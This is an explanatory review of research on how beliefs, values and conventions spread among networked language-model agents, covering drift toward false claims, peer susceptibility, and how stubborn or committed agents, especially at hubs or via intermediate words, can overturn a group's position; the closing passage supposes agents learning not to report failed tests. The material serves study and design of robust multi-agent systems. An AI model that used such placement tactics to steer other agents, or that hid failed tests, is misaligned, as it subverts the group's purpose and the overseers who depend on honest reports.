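Dhayalkar then ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on a complete graph, a ring, a star and a small-world graph. Running each of four claims five times on each graph made 80 groups per model and 640 in total.

Switching layouts changed a model's final belief in the false claims by at most 0.11, while switching models changed it by up to 0.82. The smallest models account for some of that range, but even without them, final belief ranged from 0.14 in Llama groups to 0.79 in Gemma-3 groups. That difference of 0.65 is about six times the largest effect of the layout. Gemma-2 finished at 0.35, Mistral at 0.47 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.73.

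Running 10,000 real agents would have cost too much, so the large simulations used a rule fitted to each model. The rule takes an agent's belief and one peer's, looks up the measured responses to the nearest combinations, and interpolates between them. In the 12-agent groups, it predicted the next answer better than DeGroot averaging, whose errors were 1.28 to 4.05 times as large.

Each model's rule ran for 30 rounds in 1,620 simulations, on 27 graphs with algebraic connectivity from 0 to 5.49. Neither connectivity nor the average number of peers explained any of the variation in final belief by itself. For the two smallest models, groups that started with an average belief of 0.3 ended with the same average as groups that started at 0.7.

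### How a small drift adds up

If each round of exchange raises the group's average by b, an average that starts at m rises to m + Tb after T rounds, up to a maximum of 1. With b = 0.02, an average that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.36 after three rounds and 0.90 after 30.

A constant drift is too simple, because agents near certainty have little room left to move. Suppose instead that each agent averages what it reads and then goes a tenth of the way towards a view of 0.9 that all copies of the model share. With balanced weights, the group's average becomes

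0.9 + (m − 0.9) × 0.9ᵀ.

| Round | Group that starts at 0.30 | Group that starts at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

After three rounds, 73% of the initial difference between the two groups remains, but only 4% remains after 30. A short debate therefore limits how far a group can drift, which is another reason to stop early.

The graph doesn't appear in the formula because averaging with balanced weights doesn't change the group's average, and the shared view moves that average by the same amount on every graph. Unbalanced weights can change how the average moves but not where it ends up, because averaging has no effect once all the agents hold the shared view. This fits the finding that the graph had little effect on where groups of identical agents ended up.

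Dhayalkar suggests testing a model before using it in a group, by running pairs of agents on claims known to be false and checking whether belief rises. This takes little compute, but the average drift can mislead. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3 had slightly negative drift on false claims, yet 83% and 88% of their large simulated groups ended up believing them. The average covers every starting combination and all fifteen myths, while the groups discussed only two myths, and most of those combinations soon stopped occurring in them. A few complete group runs would reveal this problem.

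### Does the effect disappear in larger models?

Results with newer models suggest that drift isn't limited to small models, though it varies a lot. The claim that topology doesn't matter is therefore more important than it would be if only small models drifted.

In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) used software, rather than the language model, to store each agent's belief as a number and update it by a fixed rule. The language model only turned that number into a comment and other agents' comments into numbers. Twenty agents, each connected to all the others, discussed an invented policy for 20 rounds, with settings that made them adopt almost anything they read.

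All groups started at an average of 0.50. GPT-5.4 groups finished at 0.50 and GPT-5.4-mini groups at 0.44, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 groups finished at 0.15 and Llama-4-Scout groups at 0.01. The graph and the updating rule were identical, so the difference came from how each model wrote and read the comments. Agents read 19 comments each round, and even a slight misreading in one direction adds up over hundreds of comments.

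In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) directly measured the pull of models' existing opinions. Thirty agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control on random graphs. The researchers predicted each agent's next opinion from its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its initial opinion and one fixed opinion shared by all the agents.

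Including the shared opinion cut the error in the predicted group average by up to 88%. Its weight was 0.17 to 0.37, compared with 0.004 to 0.17 for the neighbours and at most 0.04 for the initial opinion. Estimating a separate weight for every connection helped little or not at all. The shared opinion may partly reflect the prompts or the way the software scored opinions, not only the models' training. For example, the researchers kept reminding agents of their assigned positions.

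### What the layout still changes

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* measures where groups end up, but not how long they take or what they cost. A designer who stops a debate after a few rounds also needs to know the time and the cost.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested speed and destination together. Twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. In DeGroot averaging, the number of rounds it takes for disagreement to halve is

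ln 2 / (−ln |μ|),

where μ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight table W. For the chain of three, μ is 2/3 and disagreement halves every 1.7 rounds. If μ is 0.9, it takes 6.6 rounds. The agents followed this curve closely, and groups with more connections agreed faster.

Yazici and colleagues also used the theory to predict whether a group would end up for, neutral or against, but it was right 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups moved against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, and many that began with a large majority on the other side switched. The prompts told agents how much weight to give their own opinions, which probably helped the speed match the theory. Without those weights, about twice as much disagreement remained at the end.

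In other experiments, layout also affected whether and when groups reached consensus. Groups with denser connections agreed faster with three of the four models that Passaro and colleagues tested. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) held the model and prompts fixed, tested groups of up to 100 agents, and found that only fully connected groups agreed consistently.

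Dhayalkar's experiments also left out much of the influence a layout normally has. Agents read one neighbour per round on every graph, so an agent in a complete graph never received eleven messages at once. This ruled out the pressure of several peers giving the same wrong answer, which made agents abandon correct answers in debates. Messages contained only a number, so good arguments could not spread either. Every group consisted of copies of one model. The comparison of 0.11 with 0.82 covers only two myths, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains.

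The results are good evidence that changing the connections among identical agents won't correct a bias they all share. They are weak evidence about how connections affect agents with different models, facts or values, because in those groups the connections determine whose views reach whom.

### Agents that never move

The large simulations also included committed agents, whose belief in the claim the software held at 0.95 throughout. In pure DeGroot averaging on a connected graph, even one such agent eventually brings everyone else to its position. In the simulations, making 10% of the agents committed moved the final average by at most 0.15.

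When 10% of agents were committed, the share of simulated groups that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 100% to zero for Llama, and from 91.4% to 70.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a group instead of capturing it.

Part of this may come from the definition of consensus, which required the standard deviation of beliefs to be below 0.12. If the calculation included the committed agents and the other 90% all held the same belief m, the standard deviation would be 0.3 × (0.95 − m). That exceeds 0.12 whenever m is below 0.55, so a group whose ordinary agents all rejected a claim would not count as having reached consensus. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama groups kept a high belief in true claims and still never met the definition.

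Agents can also compromise when their beliefs lie on a scale, but not in games where they must choose one convention or another. When Akbar and colleagues raised the share of committed agents from 5% to 40%, the other agents' average belief rose smoothly, with no tipping point. Their updating rule makes a tipping point impossible, so the result reflects the rule more than the models.

A committed agent that argues may have far more effect than one that only repeats a number. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent could take over a group if it was stubborn and persuasive enough. Their model also pulls each agent towards its own prior view, but agents can differ in that view, in how stubborn they are and in how much they influence others. The result therefore depends on the stubborn agent's position in the network.

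## How one agent's changed values pass through a group

A stubborn agent can spread its position only if the agents that read its output change theirs in response. In *ValueFlow*, Liu and colleagues measured this effect for values by scoring agents from 0 to 10 on 56 values, altering the values some of them expressed, and tracking how much the others' scores changed.

### How far a reader follows its peers

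In the first experiments, one agent read five other agents' answers to a question such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities, then answered it too. The researchers had prompted some of the five to endorse or reject the value strongly. They varied this pressure over 11 settings and fitted a straight line to the results:

y = βx̄ + c.

Here x̄ is the average score of the five answers and y is the reader's own score. The slope β is the reader's susceptibility, which is how many points its score rises when its peers' average rises by one point. The constant c holds the reader near its usual position. For example, if a reader with a β of 0.56 scores 5 when its peers average 5, then c is 2.2, because 0.56 × 5 + 2.2 = 5.

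| Model | Mean β over 56 values | Share of a deviation left after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.61 | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 18% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 3% |

The last column, β³, applies when every agent in the first layer has shifted and each later layer reads only the one before it. Liu and colleagues tested this arrangement with five agents per layer and three values, whose slopes were 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. As the formula predicts, the deviation persisted through the layers for the first value and faded quickly for the last.

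The value therefore matters at least as much as the model. For Qwen3-8B, the slope was 1.05 for preserving a good public image and 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns. A slope above 1 would make a deviation grow from layer to layer, but the 95% interval for public image runs from 0.73 to 1.44, so growth is only a possibility. Values about other people's welfare, fairness and nature averaged 0.45, compared with about 0.61 for each of the other three broad groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that widely shared moral values resist peer influence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the values of pleasure and enjoying life averaged only 0.42.

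Readers respond partly to style. When peers wrote in a confident tone but expressed no particular value, the reader's score varied by 1.9 points on average across ten values, compared with 6.1 points when they did express one. Readers were also more susceptible when their peers had different assigned backgrounds, even though the peers' average score was about the same. Variety among agents helps a group keep considering alternatives, but it may also make a deviation more persuasive when several agents share it.

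The straight line fits GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B fairly well, accounting for about three quarters of the variation in a typical value. The slope for any single value is less reliable. When the researchers wrote new questions for each value, the new ranking of the 56 values correlated at 0.60 with the old one.

### One deviation among six agents

Suppose six agents each have a β of 0.56, and agent A scores 10 on some value while the other five score 5. In a ring, two agents read A's messages. Each reads one message at 10 and one at 5, so the average it reads is 2.5 points higher than usual and the agent moves 0.56 × 2.5, or 1.4 points. In a complete graph, all five other agents read A's messages. Each reads one message at 10 and four at 5, so the average is one point higher and the agent moves 0.56 points. The total movement in the first round is 2.8 points in both groups.

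The totals match because, when every agent has the same number of peers, adding peers gives A more readers but proportionally less influence on each. With d peers per agent, A has d readers and each moves by β × 5/d, so the total is 5β for any d. When some agents have more peers than others, the total depends on the deviant agent's position. In a star, the five outer agents read only the hub, so a deviant hub moves each of them 2.8 points, for a total of 14. If the deviant is an outer agent, only the hub reads it, as one message among five, and the total is 0.56.

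What happens next depends on whether A keeps its position. If A follows the same rule as everyone else, it reads peers that score 5 and returns to 5. The group's total deviation falls from 2.8 to 1.57 in the next round and to 0.88 in the round after, in both the ring and the complete graph.

If A stays at 10, the others settle slightly above 5. In the complete graph, all five end 1.01 points higher. In the ring, A's neighbours end 1.54 points higher, the next two agents 0.51 and the agent opposite 0.29. The average shift in the ring is 0.88, about 13% smaller than in the complete graph, and it is concentrated near A. The others stay well below 10 in both groups because c pulls them back in every round.

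### Which positions spread a deviation furthest

To compare positions in a layout, Liu and colleagues define system susceptibility as

SS = (1/|O|) × Σ |yᵥ(altered) − yᵥ(baseline)| / Δ,

where O is the set of agents whose answers count as the group's output, v is one of those agents, and Δ is the distance from the altered agent's usual score to the extreme, 0 or 10, towards which the researchers push it. If the other five agents in the example count as outputs, SS after one round is 2.8/(5 × 5), or 0.112, for both the ring and the complete graph.

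The researchers altered the values of one Qwen3-8B agent at a time in a chain, a tree, a star, a mesh and two layered layouts. SS was higher when the altered agent had a central position or when its messages could reach more of the output agents, directly or through others. SS was lower when the altered agent read messages from many unaffected peers.

That last result depends on how the researchers altered the agent. They added strongly biased messages to what it read, so ordinary messages from its peers diluted the bias. Peers' messages would probably protect an agent much less if its instructions or training had changed.

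These patterns are only tendencies. Liu and colleagues combined them in a formula that multiplies β by the share of outputs the agent can reach and divides by one plus the number of peers it reads. Over 144 combinations of value, layout and position, the formula explained 12% of the variation in SS. It worked fairly well in the mesh, where the correlation was 0.67, but in the star the correlation was −0.23.

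The results also don't give a reliable ranking of layouts. Average SS, relative to how far the altered agent actually moved, ranged from 0.11 in the tree to 0.21 in the mesh. But the layouts differed in size, with four agents in the tree, six in the mesh, and nine and eleven in the layered groups, and SS is an average over the output agents. The researchers therefore compare positions within a layout instead.

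An average can also understate how far a single agent has moved. In a further 60 tests, the most affected output agent moved 2.4 times as far as the average one. In a quarter of those tests, that agent shifted by more than 30% of the intended deviation.

### From planner to finished text

In another test, three Qwen3-8B agents wrote short opinion pieces on remote work, AI in education and meaningful careers. A planner wrote an outline, a drafter turned it into about 250 words, and a reviser polished the draft without adding claims. In half of the 36 runs, the planner was told that it strongly held a certain value and should let this shape its arguments. The drafter and reviser received no such instruction. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each text endorsed the value, from 1 to 7.

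| Value | Planner's instructions | Outline | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | Ordinary | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment | Altered | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | Ordinary | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security | Altered | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Almost none of the added endorsement of national security was lost on the way. Qwen3-8B's slope for this value is 0.81, so two steps should have removed about a third of the added endorsement. Some of the loss may not show because a text can't score above 7.

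The agents' jobs probably explain more. A drafter has to turn the outline into prose, so it has little reason to evaluate the outline. Groups that divide work may therefore pass on one agent's values more completely than groups that debate. A designer could try giving the reviser the original task and the intended values, and letting it reject the outline, though the experiment didn't test this.

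All these experiments measure values that a prompt induced agents to express. Liu and colleagues did not change any model's training. An agent whose training had given it different aims might express them less openly. The experiments also don't show whether readers would keep their new positions once their prompts no longer contained the altered messages.

### If agents only averaged

A stubborn agent moves its group by only about a point because of the pull of c. Pure DeGroot averaging has no such pull, and β is effectively 1. Suppose each of the six agents gives half its weight to its own last score and divides the other half equally among its peers. In a ring or a complete graph these weights are balanced, meaning that the weights each agent receives also add up to 1, so the group's average never changes. If A starts at 10 and everyone else at 5, the average is 5.83, and all six agents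 end there. On any connected graph with balanced weights, a one-time deviation of 5 points by one of n agents shifts the final position by 5/n, however many connections there are.

This balance usually breaks when some agents have more connections than others. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) shows that if agents give equal weight to their peers, an agent's influence on the consensus is proportional to its number of connections. In a star of six agents, the hub has half of the influence and each other agent has a tenth. The same 5-point deviation therefore raises the consensus by 2.5 points if it starts at the hub and by 0.5 if it starts at another agent.

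A ring with an even number of agents never settles unless the agents give their own last position some weight. Without that weight, every other agent in the six-agent example would approach a score of 6.67 while the rest approached 5.00, and the two groups would swap scores every round.

Now suppose A's score stays at 10. An agent below 10 keeps rising as long as some of the scores it reads are higher than its own. The scores can therefore settle only at 10, so every agent approaches A's score on any connected graph, and the layout changes only how long this takes. With the weights above, the other agents cover 90% of the distance in 22 rounds on the complete graph and 33 on the ring. With 100 agents, it takes 455 rounds on the complete graph and about 8,500 on the ring.

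Most debates stop long before that, so slower spread does reduce how far the other agents move. After three rounds, the other five have moved an average of 1.36 points in the complete graph and 1.19 in the ring. Stopping after three rounds limits this movement much more than choosing the ring does.

A second committed agent changes where the others settle. If agent D, opposite A in the ring, never leaves 5, the two agents on each side settle at 8.33 and 6.67. In a complete graph, the other four all settle at 7.5, which is also their average in the ring. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that, in general, the final opinions depend only on the committed agents, provided they can influence everyone else. A designer could therefore hold some agents at the intended value, but under pure averaging the others would settle on a compromise rather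 than return to 5.

### If agents switch at a threshold

Averaging makes less sense when agents must choose between two options, such as whether to report a colleague. Suppose instead that A always expresses the deviant value, and every other agent expresses it when at least half the peers it reads do, and the intended value otherwise.

In the ring, A is half of what each of its neighbours reads, so both switch in the first round. The next two agents then have one deviant peer out of two and switch in the second round, and the last agent switches in the third. In the complete graph, A is only one of the five peers that each agent reads, or 20%, so no other agent switches. The ring therefore spreads the deviation here and the complete graph does not, although the ring spreads it more slowly under averaging.

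Ghaderi and Srikant describe a similar reversal in a game studied by the economist Glenn Ellison, in which players gain by matching their neighbours' choice between two options. The better-supported option takes over very quickly on a ring, because a few neighbours who choose it can support one another. It takes over very slowly on a complete graph, where a much larger group has to choose it before it spreads.

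The six-agent result depends heavily on the threshold. If agents needed more than half their peers to disagree, A would convert nobody in the ring either. If 20% were enough, A would convert everyone in the complete graph in one round. A single deviant's values can start to spread only if the threshold is at most 1/d, where d is the number of peers each agent reads, which is 50% for two peers, 33% for three and 20% for five.

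The outcome also depends on whether agents that have switched are equally ready to switch back. If they changed their answer every time half their peers disagreed with it, every agent in the ring except A would keep switching back and forth forever.

### Which rule fits real models

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how models' answers change with the share of peers who disagree. In each prompt, they told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question, and what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. The model then gave a final yes or no. The 45 questions covered green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI, and the researchers repeated each condition 30 times.

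The measured curves relating the model's chance of switching to the share of peers that disagreed were S-shaped. The model rarely switched when few peers disagreed, switched much more often over a fairly narrow range, and almost always switched when a large share did. This is closer to a strict threshold, which would produce a single step, than to averaging, in which the chance of switching would equal the share of peers that disagreed and the graph would be a straight line.

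The table gives the share of disagreeing peers, to the nearest percent, at which Gemini switched half the time on green energy.

| What the question asked about | From no to yes | From yes to no |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 93% | 63% |
| Intentions | 84% | 77% |
| Beliefs | 68% | 69% |
| Values | 63% | 85% |
| Opinions | 62% | 80% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare the differences between the two directions to human biases, such as giving more weight to negative information. A simpler explanation is that the assigned answer sometimes conflicted with the model's default answer. A model may readily agree that it values green energy but be less likely to say that it has a "positive feeling" about it, because language models often deny having feelings. An assigned answer that conflicts with the default should be easier to overturn, much as c pulls agents back in the fitted line.

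In a ring, a single deviant agent makes up 50% of what each of its neighbours reads. That is below Gemini's threshold for values in either direction, so most neighbours should resist in any one round. GPT-4o-mini switched at about 40–50%, so its agents would often follow a deviant neighbour in a ring but rarely follow one deviant among five peers. For that model, whether the deviation spreads could depend on the layout. Both predictions extrapolate from the data, because the experiment used ten peers, and GPT-4o-mini answered only economic questions about green energy.

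With a smooth curve, a deviant agent's values can also spread slowly where a strict threshold would stop them. If a committed deviant has a 5% chance of converting a neighbour in each round, and the neighbour never switches back, the chance of conversion passes 50% after 14 rounds. A layout that seems safe in a three-round test may be unsafe in a group that runs all day.

#### Why one experiment found a line and the other an S

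*ValueFlow* found roughly straight lines, which are compatible with the threshold result. Its score for a value is an average over ten questions, and an agent may switch its answer to each question at a different level of pressure. If the ten thresholds were spread evenly from 10% to 100% of the peers, each extra tenth would change one more answer and the average would rise in a straight line. Averaging may therefore be a good approximation for a general attitude that shows up in many small decisions, but a threshold is probably better for one important yes-or-no decision.

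#### Groups that could neither spread nor correct a view

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also put 100 Gemini agents on ten graphs and asked them whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. A random 20% of the agents began with the minority answer. When that answer was yes, the agents on every graph agreed on no within about five rounds. When it was no, the agents on the complete graph never reached agreement in ten runs, and neither did those on two of the other graphs. On a lattice, where agents read only those nearby, the minority answer disappeared in every run, after 4.8 rounds on average.

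The measured thresholds can explain this. On that question, Gemini needed 55% disagreement to switch from yes to no but 95% to switch from no to yes. In the complete graph, every agent in a "no" minority faces about 80% disagreement and the majority faces only 20%, so neither side switches. In the lattice, some minority agents happen to have almost no neighbours who agree with them. They switch, which leaves nearby minority agents more isolated, and the minority gradually disappears. When agents switch only above a threshold, dense connections can therefore keep a deviation from spreading and also keep the group from correcting it.

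#### A persuader that never yields

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested a committed agent that argues for its position. Agents running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models discussed policy statements for ten rounds on five graphs taken from Twitter. The committed agent was always the one with the most followers. In the densest graph, 22–52% of the other agents moved noticeably towards its position, depending on the model, compared with 69–83% in the four sparser graphs.

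This result fits both dilution and a threshold, since each agent in a dense graph reads more messages from agents other than the persuader. It is evidence against the idea that sparse connections always limit a deviant agent's influence. But there was only one dense graph (density 0.65). Agents close to the persuader also started with views nearer to its own, which could explain part of the gap.

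The pattern reversed when a second persuader argued the opposite case. In the dense graph, 49–68% of agents moved towards the first persuader, compared with 37–55% in the other graphs. Final views were much closer to what each model would have said without any discussion. The model's own view seems to have had more influence when two persuaders opposed each other, which pure averaging can't explain.

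#### Responses that fit neither rule

Averaging and threshold rules both assume that an agent weighs a deviant message against the others it reads. In the six-agent test of *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, agents running grok-4.3 weighed a false report only against their own source. The false report eventually reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in the complete graph. The prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. The test therefore shows what happens if messages don't weaken one another's influence, but not how often that happens.

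Models can also respond to the mere mention of a norm. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models conformed about as often when a few people had casually mentioned a norm as when executives had ordered it. Average conformity was between 80% and 88% at every level of authority. If agents treat one remark as the group's norm, reading messages from more peers may not weaken its influence much.

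An agent's influence also depends on how far it deviates from the group. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* found that models conformed readily to answers close to their own and hardly at all to distant ones, whereas under averaging a more extreme message always has a stronger pull. The paper suggests that a few peers could move a model further through a series of small, plausible steps than many peers could in a single large step. An agent whose values drift gradually may therefore influence a group more than one whose values jump from 5 to 10, as in the worked example.

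Most of the susceptibility figures come from older models, and newer ones may be harder to sway. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by having agents recommend songs after seeing how many recommendations each song already had. Popularity moved models without built-in reasoning 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as it moved reasoning models. GPT-5's results were close to those for people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models that reliably solved a set of tasks conformed to a wrong group only 10.4% of the time, but each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Greater ability might protect a model less on questions of values than on questions of fact, because a question of values may have no answer that the model can reliably work out.

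## How many committed agents it takes to overturn a group's convention

Agents that work together for long enough can settle on conventions that nobody gave them, such as which word marks a task as finished. Committed agents, which always use a different word, can sometimes replace the group's convention. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that does this in at least half of the runs. It was 25% in experiments with people and ranges from 10% to 40% in theoretical models. Passaro and colleagues measured it in groups where each language-model agent can interact with only some of the others. They found that when a group is slow to agree, its convention can also be easier to overturn.

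### The naming game

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's 16 agents, which gained points when they chose the same letter, played a version of the naming game. In the simplest version, each agent keeps a list of words for one object. A speaker says a word from its list. If the listener also has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. As random pairs repeat this, the whole population settles on one word without central control.

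Passaro and colleagues kept the rules and payoffs of the letter game but used two words instead of ten letters. Before each choice, an agent reads a record of its last five games. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group, so nothing in it rewards agreement across the population.

Passaro and colleagues used tables of responses from four language models, because calling a model for every move of 100,000 agents would cost too much. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had extracted the tables for *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. A remembered game has four possible outcomes, because each player chose one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five games can therefore have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024, or 1,365, different records. For each record, the table gives the model's probability of choosing each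 word next. In a check with Phi-4 and a memory of three games, the model's actual choices differed significantly from the table for 4 of 64 records, when chance alone would produce about three.

The other models were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, and all four date from 2024 or early 2025. The games used eleven word pairs, such as she/he and tall/short, from a dataset of social stereotypes. For each model, the strong word in a pair is the one that a fully mixed group of its agents prefers, and the other is the weak word.

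### Slower agreement on sparse networks

Passaro and colleagues ran groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four networks. With 10,000 agents, the networks looked like this:

- In the fully mixed group, which is a complete graph, any agent can meet any other.
- In the uneven network, agents have 8.6 connections on average. About half have only four or five, while a few hubs have up to 100.
- In the nearly even network, the average is 4.8, and five agents in six have four or five.
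- In the sparse regular network, every agent has exactly four connections, chosen at random.

In a group of N agents, a round is N games, so each agent plays twice per round on average. A group counts as having reached consensus once 98% of recent games end in a match.

With QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4, the fully mixed group agreed fastest, followed by the uneven network, the nearly even one and the regular one. QwQ groups on the regular network took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as fully mixed ones, depending on the word pair. A few more connections removed most of this delay. With 16 connections per agent, no word pair took QwQ groups more than 1.8 times as long, although each agent could meet only 16 of the 9,999 others. Llama didn't follow the pattern, and three of its word pairs reversed it.

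Part of the delay comes from meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the connections of the uneven network before every game but kept each agent's number of connections the same. This sped up agreement by a median of 14%, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. Fixed neighbours can apparently settle on one word among themselves and keep it while the rest of the group switches to the other.

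Fixed neighbours can also make agreement possible. Fully mixed Llama groups of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old". On the regular network with fixed neighbours, they agreed in every run, usually within about 80 rounds, but they never agreed when the neighbours were reshuffled.

The network seldom changed which word won. The same word won most runs under all conditions in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, excluding Llama's two word pairs that fail to converge in large mixed groups. In one of the two exceptions, fully mixed GPT-4o groups chose "tall" over "short" at least 99.5% of the time, while groups on the regular network chose "short" at least 94.5% of the time.

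### Easier takeover on sparse networks

To measure critical fractions, Passaro and colleagues filled the memories of 10,000 agents with one word from a pair. They then made a fixed share of the agents, the committed ones, say the other word in every game, and ran each case 200 times. The table gives the median critical fraction across the word pairs, with the committed agents at random positions.

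| Model | Word the group starts with | Regular | Nearly even | Uneven | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
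| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Committed agents had to make up 29% of a fully mixed group to overturn Phi-4's strong word, but only 13% of a group on the regular network, where Phi-4 was slowest to agree initially. The order was the same for both words with GPT-4o and for weak words with QwQ. It was reversed for Llama's strong words, which took 31% to overturn on the regular network and 24% in the fully mixed group. The remaining two rows show no clear trend.

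The share of committed agents needed varies widely between words, which the medians don't show. In one QwQ case, a fully mixed group kept using one word until 99% of the agents were committed to the other, while switching in the opposite direction took 1.3%. Some Llama groups stopped using their word without any committed agents, and the table excludes these because there was no stable convention to overturn.

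#### Hubs, random positions and the edge of the network

The position of the committed agents made a large difference on the uneven network. The median critical fraction over all models and words was 3% when they were the best-connected agents, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected.

The gap nearly disappears if one counts games instead of agents. The software picks connections at random, so an agent with twice as many connections plays twice as often. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have 54.8 connections on average, compared with 8.64 for the whole group, so they take 2.5% × 54.8/8.64, or 16%, of all turns.

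| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed | Approximate share of all turns |
|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 2.6% | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 17% |

The same calculation for the nearly even network gives about 13% of turns for all three positions. Committed agents therefore seem to need a certain share of the group's interactions to overturn a convention, and fewer of them are needed to reach that share if they occupy hubs. If so, limiting how often a hub interacts should protect a group almost as well as removing the hub, but the experiment did not test such limits.

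### Why slow agreement doesn't prevent takeover

Suppose 13% of the agents are committed and sit at random positions. In a fully mixed group, each ordinary agent meets a committed one in about 13% of its games. The chance that at least three of its last five partners were committed is 1.8%.

On the regular network, about 8.5% of ordinary agents have two or more committed agents among their four neighbours, so they meet the new word in at least half of their games. Averaged over all ordinary agents, the chance that at least three of the last five partners were committed rises to about 8%. An agent that switches keeps meeting the same neighbours, and together they can form a cluster where the new word is the norm.

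Such pockets also explain why the first agreement is slow to form. Before a group has a convention, both words have pockets, and one word has to gradually replace the other. Once everyone uses the same word, only the committed agents can start new pockets. Fixed neighbours can therefore delay the first agreement but also make it easier to overturn.

This account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Llama's strong words were harder to overturn on sparse networks. Perhaps Llama tends to return to the strong word when its record is mixed. Fixed neighbours would then help one another restore the old convention.

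Passaro and colleagues also didn't measure critical fractions with reshuffled neighbours. But their equations imply that a large regular network behaves exactly like a fully mixed group if its connections change before every game, because each game then pairs two random agents. For Phi-4, constant reshuffling should speed up agreement and raise the critical fraction for strong words from 13% to 29%. For Llama, it should lower that fraction from 31% to 24%. Random peer rotation in a debate is similar, but it changes the connections only once per round.

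The critical fractions are also weak evidence about short tasks. A run counted as a takeover no matter how late the new word won, and runs could last up to 100,000 rounds. A group that stops after three rounds may finish before committed agents can change much, even if there are enough of them to win eventually.

### Group size and the choice of words

These figures come from 10,000 agents, and smaller groups can behave differently. In the journal version of the group-size paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) show that fully mixed groups become more predictable as they grow, until every run that reaches agreement ends with the strong word. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A single agent's preference also may not predict the group's. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred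 "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the critical fraction can also rise or fall as a fully mixed group grows, before it levels off. In small groups it may vary a lot between runs, because a few chance encounters affect everyone's memory. One committed agent in a group of six makes up 17% of the group, which is above Phi-4's critical fraction for the regular network and below the one for the fully mixed group, but neither figure can predict what six agents would do.

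The choice of words can matter more than a group's size or layout. *Indirect tipping* uses a mathematical model of large, fully mixed groups to compare every pairing of eight words for emotions. In groups based on a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were.

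Committed agents can exploit this by going through a third word. If a group resists a direct change from A to B, it may still accept C in place of A, and then B in place of C. Such a detour sometimes needed fewer committed agents than the direct change, or worked where the direct change was impossible. But fewer than 10% of routes through one other word reduced the total number of committed agents over both steps. Passaro and colleagues allowed only two words, so their critical fractions don't account for detours.

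### What conventions share with values

Conventions and values can both persist because agents expect others to follow them. If every agent in a group reports its failed tests, a new agent that reads their messages will probably do the same. If none of them does, the new agent may learn not to report its own. A program can't prove the majority wrong in either case by checking a calculation.

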